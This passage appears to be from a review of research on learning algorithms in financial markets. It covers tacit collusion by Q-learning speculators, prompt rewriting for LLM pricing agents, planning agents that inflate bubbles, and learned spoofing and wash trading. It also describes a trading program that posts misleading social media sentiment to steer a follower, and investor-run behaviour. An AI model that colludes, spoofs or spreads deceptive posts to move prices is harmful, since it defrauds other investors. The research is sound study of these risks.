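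Retraining less often strengthens the effect. Each batch of results is then larger and less affected by random variation, so a model that is heading towards high prices is less likely to change course by chance. The range of starting points with an uncertain outcome shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch halves the range. Developers retrain infrequently to save on computing, so cheaper computing might weaken the effect by leading them to retrain more often.

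This is a theoretical result, and it depends on developers using sellers' profits to retrain a shared model. Fish and colleagues excluded their agents' queries from training, so this mechanism cannot explain the high prices those agents set.

### Instructions rewritten for profit

Sellers can improve an agent without retraining it by having another language model rewrite its instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two agents competed in several simulated markets under the same instructions. A language model then read the results and revised the instructions to increase profit. The process ran for three rounds, and a rule prohibited using the instructions to pass secret information between the agents.

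Prices were already above the competitive level before the agents' instructions were rewritten, and total profit did not change significantly afterward. But prices became steadier, and each agent's profit moved closer to its share of monopoly profit. The change in individual profits was statistically significant by the third round (p = 0.03). The revised instructions told agents to keep price differences stable and avoid charging exactly the same price. These instructions also worked in markets that were not used in the rewriting.

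Both agents always received the same revised text, which makes coordination easier. Competing firms would normally improve their instructions separately, and the experiment with cautious and aggressive wording suggests that each might do better by making its agent undercut its rivals. Tian's result is therefore most relevant where one supplier writes the instructions for several sellers.

### Capability, similarity or instructions

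The evidence is clearest for the effect of instructions on prices, because researchers changed the wording while keeping the model and the market the same. Prices changed a great deal, and in the same direction for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Similarity between the agents has less consistent effects. In Lee's markets, agents using the same model did not earn higher profits on average, and in Keppo and colleagues' markets, agents using models of different sizes kept prices high. Giving the agents different goals or information lowered prices more reliably than giving them different models. If sellers share a supplier, the goals and data it gives their agents may therefore affect prices more than the model it chooses.

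None of these experiments isolates the effect of capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ in both training and reasoning ability, and the models in Lee's markets come from different companies. Agents clearly need some competence, since the weakest models could not find a profitable price even without a rival. Beyond that point, prices in these experiments did not steadily rise or fall as models improved. A cleaner test would compare two small agents, two large agents and a mixed pair, all from the same model family and with the same instructions.

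## Reinforcement-learning speculators that learned to trade less aggressively

Speculators who compete for the same profit can earn more if they all trade less. Dou and colleagues found that Q-learning programs can learn to do this without communicating. When prices contained little noise, the programs learned to respond to unusual price moves by trading aggressively, and the threat of this response deterred them from trading too much. When prices were noisy, bad luck led the programs to abandon aggressive trading. Better algorithms would probably learn the deterrence more easily, but they should also correct the mistakes caused by bad luck.

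### The simulated market

Each period, the participants trade a new asset that expires at the end of the period, such as an option on its last day. Its value averages 1 and has a standard deviation of 1. Two speculators know the value in advance. Noise traders place random orders with a standard deviation of σu.

Information-insensitive investors ignore news about the asset and buy more when it looks cheap. They could be retail investors who follow chart patterns, or pension funds that buy options as a hedge. If the price is p, they buy −ξ(p − 1) units, so ξ measures how strongly they trade against price changes. The market maker sets prices as in Kyle's model, except that it also tries to limit its own holdings.

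In the main simulations, ξ is 500, so the information-insensitive investors absorb almost every order, and each unit a speculator buys raises the price by about 1/500, or 0.002.

The earlier example of two speculators shows why they would gain from holding back. As a cartel, each buys 3 units of an asset worth 12 more than its price. Their purchases raise the price by 6, so each earns 3 × 6 = 18. If one of them buys 4 instead, the price rises by 7. That speculator then earns 4 × 5 = 20, which is 2 more than before, while the other earns 3 × 5 = 15, which is 3 less. Both have the same incentive to buy the extra unit, so under competition both buy 4 and each earns 16.

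The simulated market works the same way with larger numbers. When the asset is worth 1 more than average, each of the two speculators would buy about 167 units under competition and 125 in a perfect cartel. Averaged over all asset values, each would earn about 49 per period under competition and 55 in the cartel, which is only about an eighth more.

Each program's inputs are the current value and the previous period's price and value. With 10 possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, its table has 46,500 cells. The learning rate α is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.95. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment, each lasting until no program's strategy had changed for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, depending on the experiment.

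### Punishing an unusual price

With σu at 0.1, noise moves the price by only about 0.0002. A speculator that switches from the cartel amount to the competitive amount moves it by 0.083, so overtrading is almost perfectly detectable from the price. The average profit gain in this market was about 0.75, and the speculators earned about 10% more than they would have under competition.

Dou and colleagues explain how the programs get there:

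1. While both programs trade mostly at random, large orders earn the most, so their estimates in the table are high.
2. As random trading fades, both programs place large orders. Prices move strongly towards the asset's value, profits fall, and the estimates for large orders gradually decline.
3. Where the last price moved only moderately, small orders eventually have the higher estimate. Both programs then place small orders, which keep the next price move moderate and make small orders look better still.
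4. After a large price move, large orders still have the higher estimate, so both programs trade aggressively for a while.

The last step works as a punishment, although neither program reasons about threats. It resembles the price triggers in the game theory described earlier.

To test whether a price move would trigger aggressive trading, the researchers added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the trained programs. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade provoked no response on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% provoked similarly aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker response in the one after. When the researchers forced one speculator to overtrade for a period, both speculators traded aggressively in the next one and earned less than normal.

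In a theoretical strategy with similar responses, the trigger is about 2.8 standard deviations of noise away from the expected price, and a crossing leads to punishment about a third of the time. Two speculators that never overtraded would then set off a punishment by mistake about once every 1,300 periods.

The profit gain of 0.75 is only slightly higher than random choice would produce. The 15 order sizes ran only from just below the cartel amount to just above the competitive amount, and by the model's formulas, two programs that picked among them at random would have a profit gain of about 0.68. The better evidence is that the profit gain fell to zero when Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, so the programs needed that price to keep trading less aggressively.

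### Giving up after bad luck

With σu at 100, noise typically moves the price by 0.2, more than twice the effect of the overtrading described above, so a speculator can infer little from one price about what the other did. The programs did not learn trigger strategies, but they still earned more than they would have under competition.

The explanation is an asymmetry in how Q-learning corrects its errors. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than average and the rival buys the cartel amount. An order of 125 units earns 62.5 on average, and an order of 167 earns about 69. If noise traders buy 100 units, the higher price reduces the profit on the smaller order by 25 and on the larger one by 33. The larger order earns more on average, but its profit varies more with noise trading.

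A run of bad luck can push the program's estimate for the larger order below 62.5. The program then switches to the smaller order and, once random trading has faded, stops collecting evidence about the larger one, so the low estimate remains. If good luck pushes the estimate up to 75 instead, the program keeps placing the larger order, and ordinary results bring the estimate back to 69. As a result, only the errors that discourage large orders persist. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning and compare its effect to making the programs averse to risk.

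Each program would do better by trading more, but each benefits because the other also trades too little. When the researchers forced one speculator to overtrade, it earned more that period at its rival's expense, and the rival did not respond. Changing the discount factor, which sets how much weight the programs give to future profits, also made little difference, as one would expect if the programs were not deterring each other. In the low-noise market, by contrast, the profit gain rose with the discount factor.

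At σu = 250 each speculator earned about 54.5, a profit gain of about 0.9. Random orders would also produce high profits here, because the permitted orders are the same, but their profit gain is well below that, at 0.68. The programs therefore seem to have favoured small orders.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion, since the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour, as participants earning more than they would under competition while each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that over-pruning may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense. Brown's objection seems stronger for over-pruning than for price triggers, because programs that over-prune do not enforce cooperation by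 punishing rivals.

### Why collusion fades at middling noise

As noise (σu) increases, the profit gain first falls and then rises. Price triggers are the main mechanism up to a σu of about 3, and over-pruning is the main one from about 20. In between, prices are too noisy for the programs to learn triggers reliably, but losses from bad luck are not yet large enough to make them abandon large orders as often as they do at higher noise levels.

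Triggers also failed when there were few information-insensitive investors. With ξ at 5, the programs over-pruned whether σu was 0.1 or 100. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the market maker, who has more reason to price accurately when there are fewer such investors. Speculators must then trade cautiously to hide what they know, so prices carry too little information for them to monitor each other.

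That mechanism may not explain this particular simulation. At ξ = 5, the pricing formula gives the market maker's estimate of the asset's value a weight of only 0.4%. The speculators' orders are also about 100 times smaller than at ξ = 500, so the same noise is about 100 times larger relative to them. The result may therefore be mostly another effect of noise.

### Who pays

In the low-noise market, each speculator earned about 54 per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108, compared with about 98 under competition. With σu at 100, the speculators again earned about 54 each. In total, 88 came from the information-insensitive investors and 20 from the noise traders. The noise traders' loss is roughly what they pay for moving the price with their own orders (0.002 × 100²), so collusion hardly changes it, and the information-insensitive investors bear the cost of collusion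 in both markets.

Prices also become less informative. If both programs place orders of the same size, a profit gain of 0.75 means the average price reflects about 58% of what the speculators know, compared with two-thirds under competition. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness by comparing the variance of the speculators' orders with the variance of noise orders, and this measure would fall by about 23%.

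They also report that collusion reduces liquidity, which they measure by how little the market maker's holdings change when noise traders place an order. In the low-noise market, the formulas imply that a cartel would halve liquidity compared with competition, but the market maker would still take on only 0.4 units, instead of 0.2, for every million units that noise traders buy. An investor's order still moves the price by about 0.002 per unit, so the loss of information seems to be the more serious harm.

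Adding speculators made the market more competitive by all these measures. The profit gain fell as their number rose from two to nine, although in the low-noise market the decline began only at four. But a smaller profit gain can still be worth a lot of money. A cartel of nine would earn 2.8 times as much as nine competitors, so a profit gain of only 0.10 would raise their profits by 18%, which is more than two speculators could add by colluding perfectly.

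### What better algorithms and more training would change

Price triggers seem likely to survive better algorithms. When Dou and colleagues also gave the programs older prices or past orders, collusion through triggers became stronger and profits rose. A program with more memory has more evidence about whether its rival overtraded. Dou and colleagues add in the March 2025 version of their paper that more exploration must be paired with a lower learning rate for triggers to produce high profits.

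Over-pruning depends on inaccurate estimates, and the learning rate largely determines their accuracy. At α = 0.01, each estimate is about as reliable as an average of the last 200 outcomes, even after millions of them. Leaving aside future profits, the estimate for the 167-unit order would keep moving randomly up and down by about 2.4 when σu is 100. Longer training at the same learning rate would not reduce these fluctuations.

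A learning rate of 0.001 would reduce it to about 0.7, but each estimate would then need about 2,000 outcomes, and random trading in the main simulations visits each cell only about 430 times on average. A firm with more computing power could use a lower learning rate and a longer search in a simulated market, and would probably over-prune less. Consistent with this, profits from over-pruning rose with the learning rate in the March version.

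A better method could correct the error more easily. After each period, a speculator knows the price, the asset's value and its own order. If it also knows that each unit ordered moves the price by 0.002, it can work out what every other order size would have earned, much as Asker and colleagues' synchronous learners did for prices. Bad luck would then affect the estimates for all order sizes at once, and later results would correct them all. Dou and colleagues object that such methods do badly when their model of the market is wrong, which is a fair concern in a changing market.

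To test whether traders would want better algorithms, Dou and colleagues also had a second layer of Q-learning choose each speculator's learning rate. The speculators tended to settle on less advanced algorithms, even though each could have gained by upgrading alone. The researchers reason that if one upgraded, the others would too, until little profit remained for anyone.

This restraint seems unlikely among real firms. Trading firms in the race for speed faced a similar choice and bought faster connections anyway. Engineers at a trading firm could also test a better algorithm without waiting for another Q-learner to learn that it is profitable.

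Collusion also persisted across a wide range of learning rates and exploration speeds, and when the market maker was itself a Q-learner. Different starting tables made little difference. Dou and colleagues' tests all use Q-learning with a table, so they do not establish the researchers' conclusion that over-pruning is a general feature of reinforcement learning that persists in sophisticated settings. They leave neural-network learners to future work, and the strategies differ considerably in Dou's later study of planning algorithms.

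### Market makers that learn

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo apply Q-learning to market makers rather than speculators. Their programs quote prices to traders who may be better informed. As Banerjee and Szydlowski explain in *Trading against Algorithms* (2025), the programs learn to protect themselves against informed traders, but they charge more than the competitive price.

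Suppose an asset is worth either 90 or 110 with equal probability, and one trader in five knows which. The others buy or sell at random. A request to buy makes 110 more likely, so a market maker has to sell at 102 to break even on average. If two traders in five are informed, the break-even price rises to 104. A program that adapts to the share of informed traders but keeps a markup might charge 103 in the first case and 105 in the second.

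Dou and colleagues describe these market makers as having no memory of past prices. Without that memory, the market makers cannot punish a rival for undercutting, so their markup must have another cause, as the speculators' caution does in the over-pruning case. The markup affects investors more directly because it raises the cost of each trade, whereas the speculators' caution mainly makes prices less accurate.

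### Opponents that understand the learner

All the speculators in the main experiment are learning programs. A rational speculator that knew its rival's strategy would behave differently. Suppose both programs buy 146 units, halfway between the cartel and competitive amounts, when the asset is worth 1 more than average. A rational speculator in place of one of them would buy 177 units. Its profit would be 3% higher, and its rival's would be 15% lower.

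A rival that had learned price triggers would respond by trading aggressively. One that had over-pruned would keep buying 146 units and earn less than before. The programs could not have discovered this deviation, because 177 units is slightly more than the largest order the simulation allowed.

Banerjee and Szydlowski analyse a market in which rational investors do understand the learner. Their model has one large Q-learning trader and many small investors who anticipate its trades. The Q-learner keeps an estimate, Q, of how much more profitable it is to buy a share than to sell one. Its position, which ranges from one share sold to one share bought, is

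(1 − e^(−Q/β)) / (1 + e^(−Q/β))

where β is a fixed setting of the algorithm. When Q/β rises from 0 to 1, the Q-learner buys almost half a share more. When it rises from 5 to 6, the change is less than a hundredth of a share. The Q-learner therefore reacts most to news when it is unsure whether to buy or sell.

Good news about dividends raises the price, which raises Q. The Q-learner then buys, which raises the price further. Prices become more volatile than the dividends justify, and then tend to partly reverse. The volatility increases with the Q-learner's size and learning rate, so a lower learning rate would reduce it, just as it should reduce over-pruning among speculators.

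Rational investors can still be better off on average with the Q-learner in the market. They can profit from its predictable trades, and it sometimes takes the other side when they need to hedge. If most investors want to sell to reduce their risk, the price falls, which makes buying profitable, and the Q-learner learns to buy. The sellers then get a better price, although investors who wanted to buy pay more. The Q-learner can also profit, because hedgers are willing to pay someone to take on their risk.

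This result comes from mathematical analysis instead of simulation, but it relies on the simplifying assumptions that the investors know how the Q-learner works, that the Q-learner can also learn from trades it did not make, and that there are no rival Q-learners with which it could collude. In the model, a learning trader can help others even while it makes prices more volatile. This does not contradict the finding that several learning speculators can harm them.

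### Whether the results transfer to real markets

Goldstein argues that experiments with AI agents are "less subject to external validity concerns" than experiments with people. Students in a laboratory may not behave like professional traders, but a firm can trade with exactly the program that a researcher tested.

Gufler and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested Q-learning with a table. Hudson River Trading's technology blog describes a trading program that used proximal policy optimisation. In Frick's experiments, programs using this method set high prices regardless of their rival. The firm's developers gave their program a memory because it could not make good decisions from the latest market data alone. Price triggers also require memory. But the firm compared its program with a human-designed strategy, using simulated signals, and these tests do not show how several such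 programs would interact.

The simulated market would still be unrealistic even if the speculators used an exact copy of a firm's program. They have perfect information about the asset's value, and market conditions never change. The main results involve only two speculators, both using the same algorithm with the same settings. Adding speculators made the market more competitive, and changing conditions would probably make it harder for the programs to settle on any strategy.

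Training time is an even greater obstacle. Trading firms can place millions of orders in a day, but in this model each period ends only when the asset expires and its value becomes known. If a suitable contract expired every hour, 20 million periods would take about 2,300 years. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them with real money.

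That saves time, but the programs would then meet unfamiliar rivals in the market. Price triggers might break down there, as high prices did when Calvano and colleagues gave their programs new partners. Over-pruning should transfer more easily, because a program that has learned to avoid large orders will place small ones whatever its rivals do. But of the two mechanisms, over-pruning is the one that more careful training should correct.

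Wall Street has so far avoided a scandal over abuses by AI traders, according to the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton, but that is weak evidence against collusion of this kind. In the simulated market, a profit gain of 0.75 requires orders only about an eighth smaller than under competition. An investigator could not notice that difference in a real market without knowing what each trader believed the asset was worth.

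## Algorithms that learned to manipulate prices

The Q-learning speculators in the previous section earned more by trading less. When Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave simulated speculators the ability to plan in a market with momentum traders, the programs learned to trade aggressively together. They bought until the price rose above the asset's value, then sold at the expense of the traders who had followed them. Other researchers have found that a single learning program can also discover manipulation. People already knew almost all of these strategies, and each relied on a weakness the researchers had built into the market.

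### From reacting to planning

Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the planning version "coupled Q-learning". Unlike the reactive version in the previous section, it has what Dou describes as an explicit planning module, which helps the program predict how events will unfold.

Planning matters here because a speculator has to start by paying more than the asset is worth and recover the loss later. If two reactive programs each choose at random among 15 possible orders in each period, they will both follow a particular three-period plan about once in 11 million attempts. They could learn the plan piece by piece, but overpaying looks like a mistake until the program has learned what it can earn afterwards.

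Besides the informed speculators and momentum traders, the market has arbitrageurs, who buy underpriced assets and sell overpriced ones but have limited funds.

### One episode of manipulation

As a simplified example, suppose good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 106, but only two speculators know this. Each unit bought or sold moves the price by 1. If the speculators competed in the ordinary way, each would buy 2 units, the price would rise to 104 and each would earn 4.

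Instead, each buys 4 units, and the price rises to 108. Both have now paid 2 more per unit than the asset is worth. Momentum traders see that the price has risen by 8 and buy 10 units, which pushes the price to 118. Each speculator then sells 3 units, bringing the price down to 112, and keeps one unit worth 106. Each has spent 4 × 108 = 432 and ends up with 3 × 112 + 106 = 442, a profit of 10.

When the news becomes public, the price drops to 106. The momentum traders bought 10 units at 118 each, so they lose 120. Only 20 of that goes to the speculators, and the rest goes to the arbitrageurs and others who sold while the price was high. The example leaves out selling by momentum traders as the price falls, which would make the drop steeper. With bad news, the same process runs in reverse, and the speculators push the price below the asset's value.

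The speculators need momentum traders who respond strongly, which fits Dou's finding that the programs settled on destabilising strategies when momentum trading was strong. If the momentum traders had bought only 4 units, the price would have peaked at 112 and each speculator would have lost at least 3.5. A well-funded arbitrageur could also have spoiled the plan by selling 10 units to the momentum traders, which would have kept the price at 108 and left each speculator with a loss of at least 7.5.

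### Why one speculator doesn't sell early

At the peak, each speculator is tempted to sell faster than planned. If one sells 4 units while the other sells 3, the price falls to 111, and the first earns 12 while the second earns 7. If both sell 4, each earns 8. Dou calls this time inconsistency, because a plan that suited both speculators at the start no longer suits either once a large bubble has formed.

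Dou also points out that punishment can be weak. If a speculator abandons the plan before a large bubble has formed, the price is still close to the asset's value, so the others can't deprive that speculator of much profit.

The simulated speculators overcame both problems with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, which they learned without communicating. Goldstein explains that these rules resemble the price triggers in the previous section, but that a plan lasting several periods takes more to sustain.

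The discount-factor formula indicates roughly how strong the threat must be. In the example, a speculator who sells early earns 12 instead of 10 in that episode. If this ended all future manipulation, the speculator would earn 4 instead of 10 in every later episode, and the discount factor from one episode to the next would have to be at least (12 − 10)/(12 − 4) = 0.25 to deter early selling. If the speculators still created bubbles but each sold 4 units at the peak, each would earn 8 per episode, and the threshold would be (12 − 10)/(12 − 8) = 0.5.

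Suitable news may not come often. If it arrives every 20 periods and the discount factor is 0.95 per period, the discount factor between episodes is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The threat of ending manipulation altogether would then be enough, but the milder threat would not.

### What happened to profits and volatility

Goldstein reports that the speculators profited at the momentum traders' expense and that prices became more volatile and fragile. He gives no figures for either effect. In his slides for the European Central Bank, he describes the fall in price as a "crash-like reversal". Neither the reactive Q-learners nor the non-collusive benchmark followed the same path.

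The comparison with reactive Q-learners suggests that a better algorithm can change the kind of strategy a trader uses as well as how much it earns. The harm to the market also changes, because speculators who hold back make the price respond too little to news, while these speculators made it respond too much.

The comparison is between algorithms of different designs, so it does not show how the same algorithm would behave with more computing power. A planning module may help because it does more calculation, or because its designers gave it useful knowledge about how markets develop. Goldstein also describes the research as work in progress, so the results could change.

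### Learning to spoof

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply places a large order to sell. Other traders take it as a sign that the price will fall, so they lower their own prices. The spoofer then cancels the order and buys. If the price has fallen from 100.00 to 99.95, a spoofer who buys 1,000 units saves 50.

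Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, modelled a trader whose reward was the growth of an investment account after transaction costs. The trader could do nothing, or could buy or sell either of two futures contracts, with or without manipulation. They also modelled pinging, in which a fast trader places orders and cancels them almost instantly to detect large hidden ones. In a simulation based on American share indices from 1995, the manipulative strategy produced the most growth.

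Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) point out in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* that this trader's designers had already defined the manipulative actions and assumed how they would affect the market. The trader only had to learn when to use those actions, not discover spoofing itself. The model can help a regulator see which costs and penalties would make spoofing unattractive, but it is weak evidence that a program would start spoofing without prompting.

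*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) reports a stronger result from Byrd's earlier research. When other traders in the simulation took the order book into account, a sufficiently capable learning algorithm learned spoofing as the most profitable policy.

Tsaknaki and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Mizuta, in which a genetic algorithm discovered a pump-and-dump pattern in an artificial market. A pump-and-dump trader drives up the price of something it owns and then sells it. The strategy relied on traders who followed trends, as in Dou's market, but Mizuta's algorithm found it without a planning module.

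### A trading program that could post on social media

Byrd then gave a trading program a second way to influence prices. The program's only goal was to maximise its reward, which was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to buy or sell, along with a number between −1 and 1. A small language model turned that number into a social media post about the share, whose tone could range from extremely negative to extremely positive. The program had no information about what the number did.

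The other active trader, the follower, read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. Byrd ran both programs in a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one index fund. Byrd also simulated the social media feed, partly to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud.

When the program could post, its average profit per session rose by 50%, from about $533 to $803. Profits rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the program learned to use its posts to steer the follower into trades that helped the program.

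The follower's average loss rose only from about $17 to $20 per session, so the follower did not supply most of the extra $270. The program may have used the follower's trades to move the price and then profited from the replayed orders, which could not react. Chance may also explain part of the gain. The difference is only about 1.4 standard errors if the 180 trials in each condition are treated as independent, although the comparison is somewhat more reliable than that because both conditions used the same trading days.

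Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of data the program had trained on. In a separate test without the follower, the program earned more than $500 on average in its training hour, but only about $20 in a later half-hour. The experiment shows how an operator could end up with a manipulative program by connecting two ordinary tools, but it does not establish that the program would be good at manipulating prices.

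### Manipulation without followers

Tsaknaki and colleagues removed the gullible traders. Their program traded alone in a market where each order moved the price permanently, but large orders moved it less per unit than small ones. The price change was proportional to the order's size raised to the power 0.1, so an order 20 times larger moved the price only about 1.35 times as far.

A trader can exploit this by buying in 20 small steps and selling everything at once. Each purchase pushes the price up a step, while the single sale pushes it down by little more than one step. A temporary cost that rises with the size of each order limits how much the trader can profitably buy. If the permanent price change were proportional to order size, the effects of the purchases and the sale would cancel out, and the trader could not profit this way.

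After 500 practice episodes, the program had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell in the last one. This pattern came partly from the design. The simulation forced the program to end with no holdings, and one term in the reward formula favoured buying at each step. When the researchers reversed the sign of that term, the program sold first.

The researchers compared the program with a conventional method that knew the correct form of the market model but had to estimate its parameters from a limited number of trades. The results depended on how much the price moved at random:

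| Volatility | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.0020 | The conventional method earned more |
| 0.0030 | The learning program earned more |
| 0.0168 | The learning program made no statistically significant profit |

Only the highest of these values came from real data, on Microsoft's shares. At that level, even the best strategy the researchers could calculate with full knowledge of the market did not make a significant profit in 1,000 tests. The program's success at 0.0030 shows that a program can learn to exploit a weakness without knowing the equations behind it, but real prices may be too noisy for this weakness to be useful.

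*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulated one large institution and 20,000 retail traders who bought after price rises. The institution could buy, sell or do both at once, which is known as wash trading and pushed the price up in this market. An evolutionary method adjusted the institution's neural network to maximise its total return over 2,000 trading days.

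The institution learned a cycle that lasted about 222 days. It bought heavily for 26 days, pushed the price up with simultaneous purchases and sales (wash trading) for 38, sold gradually for 130 and waited 28 days for the price to recover. Its average return was 37.7%, or about 4% a year. When the researchers stopped wash trading from affecting the price, the trained network's return rose slightly, so wash trading was not the source of its profit.

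Zhou and colleagues also reduced the market to a simpler set of equations and removed the retail traders. The price still rose and fell in cycles almost as large as before. This shows that the institution's trading could sustain the cycles, but not that the institution would still make money without anyone to sell to. The cycles disappeared when price changes were proportional to order size rather than its square root.

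The institution's network had only 530 parameters, and a simpler one with 162 did about as well in its best run. Finding this scheme took very little computing power by modern standards. Whether a single trader can manipulate a simple market seems to depend on whether the market has an exploitable weakness. Planning may matter more when several traders have to coordinate.

### Rediscovered and new strategies

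People had used most of these schemes long before programs learned them. Byrd notes that American law has treated pump-and-dump schemes as securities fraud since at least 1934 and that Congress banned spoofing in 2010. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues list wash trading among the manipulative strategies that traders already know. Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describe a precedent from 1814 for Byrd's social media posts. A man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news that Napoleon was dead, and the London market rallied until the hoax was exposed.

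Tsaknaki and colleagues studied a strategy that is less familiar to the public, but economists had worked out its mathematics years earlier. The team calculated the best version of the strategy before training the program.

Rediscovery of a known scheme is still a concern because an operator who asks only for profit could end up with a program that manipulates prices, and laws that depend on a trader's intent are hard to apply to such a case. Known schemes are at least easier to look for, since investigators can check for large cancelled orders or for heavy buying followed by a rapid sale.

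None of these studies shows a scheme that was unknown to people, though the planning speculators' scheme comes closest. Driving up a price and selling to followers is an old idea, but Goldstein argues that people have been thought unable to coordinate it without explicit communication. If the result holds up, the new part is that the participants can sustain the scheme without such communication, so investigators who look for messages between them would find none.

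The experiments would probably not have revealed a completely new scheme, because most of the simulated markets contain a single asset and allow only a few kinds of action. The researchers also usually chose the weakness in advance and knew what exploiting it would look like. A program that could trade many assets on several exchanges would have far more room to find an unexpected scheme.

People might also fail to recognise a new strategy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues that AI agents could learn how people think while people remain unable, even in principle, to interpret the agents' decision rules. *Understanding the Implications of Advanced AI on Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2025) warns that advances in AI could worsen manipulation and open loopholes in regulation. These are predictions. The manipulative strategies that learning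 algorithms have found so far were easy to describe in a sentence or two.

### Whether the designers made it too easy

A reasonable objection is that these programs learned to manipulate prices because researchers had put exploitable traders in the market. Dou's momentum traders buy after price rises by definition, and Byrd's follower never learns to distrust the posts. Tsaknaki and colleagues included no such traders, but they chose a relationship between order size and price that they had already shown to be exploitable.

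The experiments need some such weakness, because a program can't learn to manipulate a market that no one can manipulate. They can therefore show whether a program can find a weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are in real markets. So whether the exploited traders are realistic matters more than the fact that the researchers included them.

Real investors do follow trends. Byrd writes that retail traders on online forums commonly assume recent sentiment predicts short-term price movements. But investors who keep losing money may change their behaviour or run out of funds, and other traders may start betting against the manipulator.

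In the example of two speculators, if the momentum traders learned from their losses to buy 8 units instead of 10, each speculator's profit would fall from 10 to 4.5. The speculators could earn that much without creating a bubble, by agreeing to buy 1.5 units each.

Learning traders can become more cautious in this way. In the simulations in *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (2023), reinforcement-learning traders became better at suppressing price bubbles when more of their training scenarios contained bubbles. Byrd suggests replacing the follower in his market with a learning trader to see how much manipulation it would take before that trader ignored the posts. Better algorithms could then protect followers as well as help manipulators, although investors who have never lived through a bubble would still be easy to exploit.

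## Investors that run the same or similar models

Many investors can place the same orders at once without colluding or manipulating anyone. They may be reacting to each other, as in a bank run, or they may be running the same model. In most trading experiments, language models have copied other traders less than people do. But more capable models make more similar decisions, which could matter a lot when they are all wrong.

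### Why one withdrawal encourages another

Investors in a mutual fund can redeem their shares by returning them to the fund for cash. If the fund's assets are hard to sell, it has to sell them at a discount to raise the cash, and the investors who stay bear the loss. Each investor therefore has more reason to redeem if others are likely to.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, put software in this position. Their fund has 50 investors with one share each, worth 1 today. Thirty of them decide whether to redeem, and the other 20 always stay. To pay out 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25. Whatever remains is then multiplied by 2θ, where θ measures the strength of the economy. If θ is 0.6, the remaining assets grow by 20%, and an investor faces these payoffs:

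| Other investors who redeem | Payoff from redeeming | Payoff from staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

In the last row, the fund sells 36.25 of its 50 to pay the 29 investors. The remaining 13.75 grows to 16.5, which the other 21 investors share.

There are two equilibria. If all 30 investors stay, each earns 1.20 and nobody gains by redeeming. If all 30 redeem, each earns 1.00, and a lone investor who stayed would get 0.79. Whatever the others do, redeeming is better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is better when θ is above about 0.76. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others do.

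### Q-learners that withdrew too often

The researchers trained 30 Q-learners together for 500,000 rounds, and repeated the training 25 times. The programs saw θ and their own payoffs, but not the formula that determined those payoffs. They coordinated almost perfectly, all redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher. At 0.56, the two choices are equally good for an investor who expects each of the others to toss a coin. The programs may have settled on this threshold because they all began training by choosing at random.

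The researchers then added default risk. The fund's remaining assets doubled with probability θ, and otherwise the investors who had stayed got nothing. The average payoff from staying was the same as before, so investors who care only about averages should have behaved the same way. The Q-learners instead kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85, well into the range where staying was better whatever the others did.

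Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, which earns 1.6 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, each default lowers a program's estimate for staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row would lower the estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, which is less than the certain 1.00 from redeeming. The program then redeems and, once its random exploration has faded, gets no more evidence about staying. The probability of five defaults in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but long training gives such a run many chances to occur. In the model, a default also hits everyone who stayed, so the programs' estimates fall together. Each program that switches to redeeming then makes staying less profitable for the rest.

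The same asymmetry made Dou and colleagues' speculators give up on large orders after bad luck. That mistake raised the programs' profits, but here it lowers them.

More training made the problem worse. At θ = 0.8, the programs first learned to stay but later drifted back towards redeeming. Programs with high learning rates drifted soonest, and the slowest learners had hardly begun to redeem when the simulation ended. A firm that used extra computing power to train for longer, without changing the method, could end up with a program more likely to redeem. Changing the fund's payoffs helped more. When investors who stayed received 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the average payoff held constant, the programs started staying at a θ about 0.20 lower.

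### Language models that disagreed

In the other half of the experiment, Anand and colleagues replaced the Q-learners with 30 copies of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They gave every copy the same prompt, which included the payoff formula, and set the model's randomness to zero. The copies all redeemed when θ was low and all stayed when it was high. In between, some redeemed and some stayed.

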